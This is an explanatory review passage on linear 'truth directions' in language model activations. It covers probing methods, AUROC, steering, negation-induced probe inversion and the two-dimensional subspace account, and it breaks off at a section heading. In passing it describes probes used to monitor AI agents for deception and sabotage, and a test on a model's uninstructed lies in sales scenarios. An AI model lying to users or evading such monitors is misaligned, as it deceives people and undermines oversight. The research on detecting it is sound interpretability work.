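# Concept directions that change with context in language models

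## Directions, probes and what it means for a direction to depend on context

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and much research on their inner workings starts from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Inputs that have some property lie further along the direction than inputs that lack it. Researchers have looked for directions for refusals, geographic locations, output formats and many other things, but they have paid the most attention to truth, the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Within one set of similar statements, a single direction often separates the true from the false almost perfectly. With an added "not", an added instruction or a different kind of task, the same direction may work less well, or may even place false statements further along than true ones, and researchers disagree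 about why.

The practical aim is to catch falsehoods. People often cannot check what a model writes, but they can still look inside the model for signs that it represents its own output as false, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) builds detectors for statements that a model believes to be false, to monitor AI agents for deception and sabotage. In medicine, the aim is to flag a wrong answer before it reaches a clinician or patient. All these uses need a readout that keeps its meaning when the wording or situation changes. For example, a lie detector whose output reversed whenever a sentence contained "not" would misjudge those sentences.

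### Activations and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a vector. Each layer of the model in turn adds its result to a running total for every token, called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the vector in the residual stream for one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields about 320 activations, and a researcher has to choose which to study.

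Most researchers probe the last token of a statement. In these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole statement. An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* also supports this choice. Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run on the same sentence about Toronto, which is true. Replacements in three places moved the answer towards "true": the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark read truth from the end of the statement, the natural place for a summary of it. The layer is harder to choose, because the representation of a statement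 can differ considerably between layers.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method needs only two averages. Collect activations for a set of true statements and a set of false ones, take the mean of each set, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation over true statements and μ⁻ is the mean over false ones. The score of a new activation h is the dot product θ·h, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A statement with a high score is classified as true. A linear probe is a classifier that scores activations along one direction.

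Logistic regression finds a direction by adjusting a vector w step by step to make its predicted probabilities agree with the labels. For each activation, it subtracts the overall mean, takes the dot product with w, and converts this score into a probability of "true" with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The final w is perpendicular to the boundary between the statements classed as true and the rest.

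Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even on clean data. Suppose the statements also vary in some other feature, such as topic, whose direction is not perpendicular to that of truth. Logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference, since that separates the classes more cleanly. Marks and Tegmark argue that the tilted vector may classify well while pointing away from the direction of truth, and that the difference of means, θ, is closer to that direction. Multiplying θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how activations vary among statements with the same label, reintroduces the tilt. So "the truth direction" always means a direction found by a particular method from particular data.

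To test whether a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers could find a truth direction in anything, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On held-out statements, probes on the randomized model did barely better than guessing, while the same probes on the trained model were perfect, so the structure comes from the model's training.

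### Scoring and comparing directions

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means that every false statement outranks every true one. Results below 0.5 are cases of inversion, which is easy to mistake for a loss of information. Reversing the sign of a probe with AUROC *a* gives a probe with AUROC 1 − *a*, so an inverted probe still carries information about truth, as Jayabahu (2026) stresses in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A probe that had lost this information would have an AUROC near 0.5.

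To measure transfer, researchers fit a probe on inputs from one context and compute its AUROC on inputs from another. They also compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

Cosines need careful interpretation in spaces this large. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have a cosine of roughly 1/√*d* in size, which is about 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore larger than chance would usually produce, but the directions are still close to perpendicular. A low cosine also doesn't show that two probes detect different things. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) used different methods to build two directions in that model. Each separated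 questions about real entities from questions about invented ones almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was 0.11. This is possible partly because activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most, and a difference between probes along the low-variance directions hardly affects their scores. Ying and colleagues found that plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred, while a version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. Where cosine and transfer conflict, transfer is the better guide to what a probe can do.

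### Four statements in two dimensions

A made-up example shows how a probe can be right every time in one context and wrong every time in another. In this example, a model's activations consist of only two numbers. The first records whether the statement is true, as +1 or −1. The second records whether the city and country in the statement belong together, as +2 or −2. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might pick up this kind of "close association" instead of truth.

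| Statement | Truth value | Activation | Score, probe from affirmative pair | Score, probe from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

For the two affirmative statements, subtracting the false statement's vector from the true one's gives the direction (2, 4), and logistic regression on the same two points would find the same line. The probe scores them 10 and −10, an AUROC of 1. On the negated pair it gives the true statement −6 and the false one 6, an AUROC of 0. The model is not at fault, since its first number is correct in all four cases. The probe fails because it gives more weight to the second number, which matches truth in affirmative sentences but is reversed in negated ones.

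A probe fitted on the negated pair alone gets the direction (2, −4), whose cosine with (2, 4) is −0.6. A probe fitted on all four statements gets (2, 0), which ranks them all correctly. A direction that works in both contexts can therefore exist even when probes fail to transfer between them. Someone who saw only the probes with directions (2, 4) and (2, −4) could miss this and conclude that the model has two nearly opposed representations of truth.

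Whether the direction from the affirmative pair also classifies negated statements correctly depends on the relative sizes of the truth and association numbers. The truth number is a general component, meaning it is the same in every context considered. The association number is a context-specific component, whose relation to truth changes sign between contexts. If association took the values ±0.5 instead of ±2, the affirmative pair would give the direction (2, 1), and the true and false negated statements would score 1.5 and −1.5, which is the correct order. Both correct and inverted orders occur in real models, with near-complete inversion in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

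The affirmative pair alone could not have revealed the problem, because truth and association have identical labels there, and only data where the labels differ can show which one a probe tracks. Jayabahu calls this overlap perfect aliasing and studies it in a game where a model should report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on those trials are identical. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to 1.

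### Three kinds of dependence on context

Papers on this subject often say that a direction "changes" or "is not universal", and the phrase covers at least three claims.

In the toy example, the direction that best reads the concept changes with context. The best direction for affirmative sentences ranks negated sentences poorly. Most of the dispute about truth directions concerns whether the best direction changes in this way.

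A context can also move the best threshold without changing the direction. If some preceding text adds the vector (3, 0) to all four activations above, the scores from the joint probe become 8 for the true statements and 4 for the false ones. The ranking is still perfect, but a cutoff at zero now classes everything as true. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found something close to this with medical questions. They fitted probes on textbook prose and tested them on the same facts in lay language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. AUROC fell modestly, by about 0.10 on average, but for one of their four models the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles, on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models'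 own answers. It covers 90 combinations of prompt and model, and attributes most of the variation in accuracy to an offset towards one answer. In one case the model favoured "yes" on every trial, whatever the evidence. For Phi-3.5, the AUROC of the margin between the two answers stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 over 18 prompts. A drop in accuracy at a fixed cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a direction has changed. A shift common to all scores doesn't change AUROC, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

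The remaining claim is about causing behaviour. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and the later layers take the altered activation h′ as input. Marks and Tegmark did this with truth directions found from statements about cities and their negations, and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false outputs for false Spanish translations moved towards its outputs for true ones. The difference-of-means direction moved them 85% of the way and the logistic regression direction moved them 33%, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. How well a direction classifies is evidently separate from how well it steers the model. In Galeone and colleagues' experiments, the two directions that detected invented entities had cosine similarities of only 0.12 and −0.06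 with the direction for producing a refusal.

The best steering direction may vary with context. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) estimated which small change to the activation would most raise the probability of words expressing a concept, for 50 concepts in several neutral texts each. In most of the four models they tested, the directions for the same concept in different texts had cosines below 0.2. A direction estimated in another text had at most 40% of the alignment of the one estimated in the text itself. These estimates cover only small changes and their effect on output words, so they don't show whether one direction could read the same concept in all those texts.

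### Reading a statement and writing an answer

"Truth" also covers two quantities that experiments measure differently. Marks and Tegmark study the truth of statements that the model reads. The researcher writes a sentence known to be false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and records the model's activation at the end of it. The model has not produced the false statement or made an error. They explicitly exclude question answering, deception and cases where the user wants a false sentence, such as an instruction to answer wrongly.

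Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, study whether an answer written by the model is correct. The model answers a question in its own words, a second model labels the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference, and the probe reads the activation at the end of the answer. The false items are therefore the model's own errors. A probe could do well here by tracking how hard the question was or how unsure the model is, which may not matter for a simple statement supplied by someone else. Lies are another case, because the model may write something false while its activations still distinguish it from the truth. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and some of the disagreement in this field may come from assuming that they do.

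### Four views

There are four main accounts of what the experiments show. Bao and colleagues argue that the more capable models have a single general truth direction that carries over from plain statements to negations, logical combinations and question answering. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, hold that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, in which true statements separate from false ones along different lines for affirmative and negated statements. Azizian and colleagues argue that each task has its own truth direction, largely perpendicular to the others. Ying and colleagues propose that the same model contains some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in a few and some that work in only one.

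## The view that there is one general truth direction

On this view, a capable language model has a single direction along which true statements score higher than false ones, whatever their topic or grammatical form. Probes often fail to transfer, which proponents attribute to training data too narrow to separate truth from features that happen to accompany it, or to models too weak to have formed the direction.

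### Transfer between unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to rule out easy explanations for a probe's success. They wanted simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements, so that a model would very likely know whether each was true. One set has 1,496 statements about cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Every city appears once with its own country and once with a randomly drawn one, and each country is drawn about as often as it occurs in the true statements. Without this matching, a probe could do well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Another set has 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Two more sets, with 1,980 statements each, compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than".

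They also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For the "and" sentences, they made each statement true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so half of the combined sentences are true.

In the most striking case of transfer, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes only on number comparisons and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, every method they tried was more than 95% accurate. It is hard to see what a probe could learn from "eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" that would help with Spanish vocabulary, other than something close to truth. Fitting on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements matters because a big first number usually means a true statement among "larger than" statements alone, and adding "smaller than" statements breaks that link. Fitting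 on statements together with their opposites improved transfer on average, which is consistent with the idea that narrow data cause probes to learn something other than truth.

A probe might track how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. To check, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on 10,000 passages of nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where probability and truth are strongly correlated (r = 0.95), but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative.

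### Changing a model's verdict

To see whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark ran the steering experiments mentioned earlier. They showed it two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new translation to label, and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They call this difference PD. For false statements, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that, by the probe's own measure, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The effect is

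effect = (PD after steering − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. The effect of subtracting the direction from true statements was measured in the same way. The table gives the results for difference-of-means directions, all tested on Spanish translations.

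| Data used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

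A direction found from sentences about cities or numbers can thus reverse much of a model's judgement about Spanish words, which is good evidence that the model uses something the topics share. But two rows of the table fit this view less well. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish but made steering much weaker. The direction from likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly, yet it steered false statements towards "true" about as well as some of the truth directions did, so a large steering effect alone does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark do not explain either result.

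### More varied training data

If narrow data cause the failures, broader data should fix them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane is the flat boundary perpendicular to a probe's direction, so a universal hyperplane amounts to a general truth direction. The team probed the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, because these gave accuracy at least 3 percentage points higher than the residual stream.

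They first reproduced the failure in Llama-2-7B-chat. They fitted a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Both probes did worse on those eight datasets than asking the model whether each answer was correct, which was 63% accurate.

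Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from reading comprehension to sentiment analysis. Some datasets came with wrong answers, and the researchers used GPT models to write plausible ones for others. They fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and held out the other three tasks, which were short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. The held-out tasks contain the eight datasets on which the TruthfulQA probes had failed. Accuracy on these datasets rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means. In two other models, the difference-of-means probe scored higher, with 74% in Llama-2-13B-chat and 77% in Mistral-7B.

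Testing on held-out tasks is important because a probe fitted on many tasks at once could succeed on all of them by adding together a separate direction for each, which would give it no obvious advantage on a task it has never seen. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if each new task exposes another misleading feature and more examples from the same dataset only expose the same one again.

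Still, 70% is far below the near-perfect scores that probes reach within one simple topic. The difference-of-means probe in Llama-2-7B-chat scored 83% on science questions but only 59% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets themselves, logistic regression rose from 69% to 79%, so some useful information was specific to those datasets. Other parts of the shortfall are unrelated to direction. The scores are accuracies at a fixed threshold, which can fall when the best threshold changes but the direction does not. Liu and colleagues also point out that their labels follow the facts, which the model may not have learned. They conclude only that a universal hyperplane "may indeed exist".

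### Stronger models

Bao and colleagues argue that some models have a general truth direction and others don't. They fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements, for six topics: cities, animals, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish words and assorted scientific facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics in both its base and chat versions. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, also in both versions. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on five, and the instruction-tuned version on all six. Bao and colleagues used four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, and the choice of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-chat upwards. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models rather than from the probing methods, which earlier critics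 had blamed.

They suggest that capability helps partly through broader knowledge and better understanding of language, but they do not establish this. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements were clearly separated only for Spanish vocabulary, so this model may represent truth in only some domains. Marks and Tegmark also found better transfer in larger models, and suggest that these models represent more general concepts, which capture what varied inputs have in common. As in the example with Paris and Japan, a model with a strong enough truth component would pass the negation test even if it still represented association.

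The trend is suggestive, but the threshold of 0.5 is so low that a topic with an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models also differ in much more than capability, including their training data. Mistral-7B, the one model from another family, fits the pattern. Its general ability is between that of Llama-2-13B-chat and Llama-3.1-8B, and its probes transferred on four topics and barely on a fifth.

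Bao and colleagues went beyond negation in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted on simple affirmative and negated statements transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" on every topic, although "or" was harder for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. The same probes also worked above chance on questions with answers. These included 50 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On MMLU, probes fitted on simple statements generally did better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. That is surprising if each task has its own truth direction, since fitting on the task should then help. But the MMLU probes may have done worse because they had only about 4,000 training examples for activations of 4,096 numbers, and because exam questions probably give a noisier signal than "The salmon is a fish".

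Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. So a direction learned from simple statements carries some information about a model's own errors, but the probe missed most of them.

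### Why training might produce a truth direction

A language model learns to predict the next token in both true and false text, so it is not obvious why it should keep track of which is which. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doing so helps the model predict text, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a writer says that the moon landing was a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely. A model that represents the moon claim as false can adjust its next predictions accordingly.

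They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled as certainly not having happened, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is rather indirect, because an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as "false" under these labels.

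The main argument uses an artificial world. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. They might stand for "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose a model has memorized all the facts but ignores whether the first attribute was correct. It has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be certain of the correct attribute after a true pair, and can spread its probability evenly over all attributes after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

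H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive is small but not zero when falsehoods are rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, could do the checking with a single layer:

1. The subject contributes a vector for the attribute that the model expects, minus a vector for the subject itself.
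2. The attribute that actually appears contributes a vector for the subject it belongs to, minus a vector for itself.
3. The layer averages these contributions and adds them to the activation. If the attribute is correct, they cancel. If it is wrong, they remain and make the activation longer.
4. Normalization, a standard operation that rescales activations to a fixed length, shrinks the longer activation more.

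A simple case shows how this produces a direction. Suppose that the vectors in steps 1 and 2 all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The activation at the attribute also contains the token's own vector and a vector that marks its position, each of length 1. After a true pair, only these two remain, and the activation has length √2. After a false pair, four more vectors remain, each halved by the averaging, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × (1/2)² = 3. Normalization divides the activation by its length, which leaves a position component of 1/√2 (0.71) for true pairs and 1/√3 (0.58) for false ones. A probe that reads only the position component can separate them. These values are the same for every subject, so one direction works for every fact the model has memorized. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false at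 this token in their model.

A one-layer model trained with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99 learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false examples. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute after a false pair. This order makes sense, since a model can't detect a mismatch until it can predict the correct attribute. Small transformers trained on English sentences showed the same order.

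The evidence is weaker in pretrained models. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false text to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again. Copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training show how the signal grew. The test used four statements, with context that was either all true or all false. The memorization column gives the share of final words that the model completed correctly, and the last column is for a probe that predicts whether the context was true.

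| Training step | Memorization | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorization rises faster at first, but the two overlap and there is no abrupt second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

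The small models also learned only one type of fact at a time, such as where people work. The experiments therefore show why a truth direction might form, but not that facts about cities and Spanish words would share it. The argument about prediction loss does give a reason to expect one shared direction. If a false claim about the moon makes a false claim about the Earth more likely, a signal that covers both topics is more useful than one that covers only the moon.

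### Predictions and concessions

If there is one general direction, probes should fail to transfer less often as researchers fit them on more varied data and as models improve. Bao and colleagues expect the direction for affirmative statements to line up with the general one as models become more capable, so that negation would need little special treatment. Ying and colleagues later gave the view some support by fitting one probe that worked well across all their domains. They took this to mean that probes transfer poorly because they recover a general direction incompletely. The view would be damaged most if, in a strong model, probes fitted on very varied data still failed on some new kind of input.

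Supporters of this view acknowledge several limits to their findings. Bao and colleagues accept that some models have no consistent truth direction. They did not test long answers or models with more than 70 billion parameters, and they did not check whether models use the directions the study found. Liu and colleagues also left steering to future work.

Bao et al. and Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that the direction may not represent truth itself. Models learn largely by imitating human writing, and a direction for "widely believed" would pass most of the same tests. Testing on statements that most people get wrong could distinguish the two, but Marks and Tegmark deliberately used only uncontroversial facts.

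## The view that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace

On this view, a direction fitted on affirmative statements mixes two components. One points from false to true in every statement, and the other reverses when the statement contains a "not". A probe fitted on affirmative statements can therefore fail on negated ones, as in the earlier example with Paris and Japan.

### The failure on negated statements

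In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that small neural networks could distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, even on topics absent from the networks' training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for LLaMA-30b, an early Meta model with 60 layers, and tested it on negated versions of some of the original statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements in each new set are true.

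The table gives the accuracy of their probes at three late layers. In each case they trained ten probes and kept the best.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
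| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than chance on negated ones in five of six cases. On a balanced set, a misplaced threshold alone can't push accuracy below 50%, since even a probe that calls every statement true is right half the time. A probe with 37% accuracy must therefore be ranking many statements backwards. The probes were also neural networks with several layers, so the failure didn't come from restricting them to a single direction.

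In the third and sixth rows, the training data included the affirmative originals of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic. The probes still did only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different sentences. They expected more negated examples to help, but doubted that this would solve the general problem.

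### An equation with two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. They model the activation of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the dataset, which accounts for its topic and typical wording. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The equation places the four kinds of statement as follows.

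| Statement | τ | p | τp | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

Both true statements contain +t_G and both false ones contain −t_G. The sign of t_P matches the truth value in the affirmative pair and is reversed in the negated pair.

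Bürger and colleagues find the two vectors by least squares, which means choosing the t_G and t_P that make the total squared distance between the predicted and actual activations as small as possible. An ordinary probe predicts labels from activations, while this fit predicts activations from labels. When the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the solution is just a pair of averages:

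t_G = average of τ(h − μ)

t_P = average of τp(h − μ)

To get t_G, one subtracts the mean from every activation, reverses the sign of the result for false statements, and averages. For t_P, one reverses the sign for false affirmative and true negated statements instead.

Affirmative and negated sentences also differ in ways unrelated to truth, since only the negated ones contain "not". The direction of this difference is the polarity direction, which is easy to confuse with t_P. The polarity direction separates "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" from their negations, while t_P separates "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" from the two sentences about Japan. The equation has no term for polarity alone, but in balanced data the effect of polarity cancels out of both averages.

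The training statements cover the same six topics that Bao and colleagues later used, each in affirmative and negated form. The smallest affirmative set, on animals, has 164 statements. Bürger and colleagues read activations at the final full stop, in a layer where true and false statements lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. In LLaMA3-8B this was layer 12 of 32. They also found a two-dimensional truth subspace in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, and "universal" in their paper's title refers to its appearance in several model families.

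Bürger and colleagues' evidence for two dimensions also includes principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With affirmative statements alone, one truth-related component stood out, and adding negated statements introduced a second. This supports a second dimension for these sentences but doesn't rule out others that appear only with different material. They suggest examining a wider variety of statements for further structure.

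### A classifier built on the equation

The classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), works in four steps:

1. Subtract the dataset means from the training activations and find t_G and t_P by least squares. Only t_G is needed from here on.
2. Find the polarity direction with a logistic regression that predicts whether each statement is affirmative or negated.
3. Reduce every activation to two scores, its dot products with t_G and with the polarity direction.
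4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from these two scores.

If x is the score on t_G and y is the score on the polarity direction, the last step gives

probability of "true" = σ(w₁x + w₂y + b)

where w₁, w₂ and b are fitted numbers. With w₁ positive, the classifier calls a statement true when x is above −(w₂y + b)/w₁. Polarity can therefore move the threshold, which helps if negated statements tend to score higher or lower overall, but it can never reverse the meaning of the score on t_G. Despite the two dimensions in the theory, TTPD reads truth along one direction.

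TTPD classified simple factual statements with 94% accuracy. A harder test used lies that the model told without being instructed to, in realistic scenarios such as selling something. The scenarios come from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), in which Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that needs no access to activations. The detector asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and classifies the pattern of answers.

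Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 52 of these scenarios and applied TTPD to what it wrote. They first reported an accuracy of 95 ± 2% for TTPD, and later reported 93.8 ± 1.5%. In the first report, ordinary logistic regression reached 79 ± 8% and contrast-consistent search reached 73 ± 12%. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction without truth labels by requiring opposite verdicts on opposite statements.

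The direction was fitted on short sentences that the model merely read, such as "Indium has the symbol As", yet it separated the model's honest replies from its lies in a longer exchange, which is very different from the training data. But the test was small. With only 52 scenarios, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from chance in the choice of scenarios alone.

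Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, started from the same six topics and placed the statements in conversations that varied in ways these scenarios did not. Truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

### When a probe inverts

The equation makes a precise prediction about when an affirmative probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, the mean of the true ones minus the mean of the false ones is 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). The factor of 2 does not affect the direction, so the affirmative and negated truth directions are

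t_A = t_G + t_P

t_N = t_G − t_P

Suppose that a difference-of-means probe, fitted on affirmative statements, scores negated ones. The average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones is proportional to

t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two vectors. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly on average. If t_P is longer, it inverts. If they are equally long, the two groups get the same average score and the probe does no better than guessing. The terms that contain both vectors cancel, so the rule holds whether or not t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

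If they are perpendicular, t_A and t_N are equally long, and their cosine similarity is

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

In the Paris and Japan example, the lengths are 1 for truth and 2 for association, so the formula gives a cosine of −0.6, as found there.

Real activations at the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied are close to the balanced case. Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P each explained about 33% of the truth-related variance at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the balance changes with depth. Equal shares imply a cosine near zero, which is consistent with Bürger and colleagues' finding that t_A does not separate true from false negated statements in LLaMA3-8B. The two directions leave about a third of the variance unexplained, so the equation is a good but incomplete summary at that layer.

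The same algebra shows how much negated data a probe needs. If a fraction *f* of the training statements are affirmative, and truth is balanced within each polarity, the difference of means points along

f t_A + (1 − f) t_N = t_G + (2f − 1) t_P

t_P drops out when there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, leaving only t_G, but most of it stays when few statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so *f* was about 0.97 and the formula keeps 93% of t_P. This may be why the extra data helped so little. It isn't a full explanation, because their probes were neural networks and accuracy on negated facts did rise from 37% to as much as 60%. Even so, their result is weaker evidence against a shared truth direction than it first seems.

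### A two-by-two test

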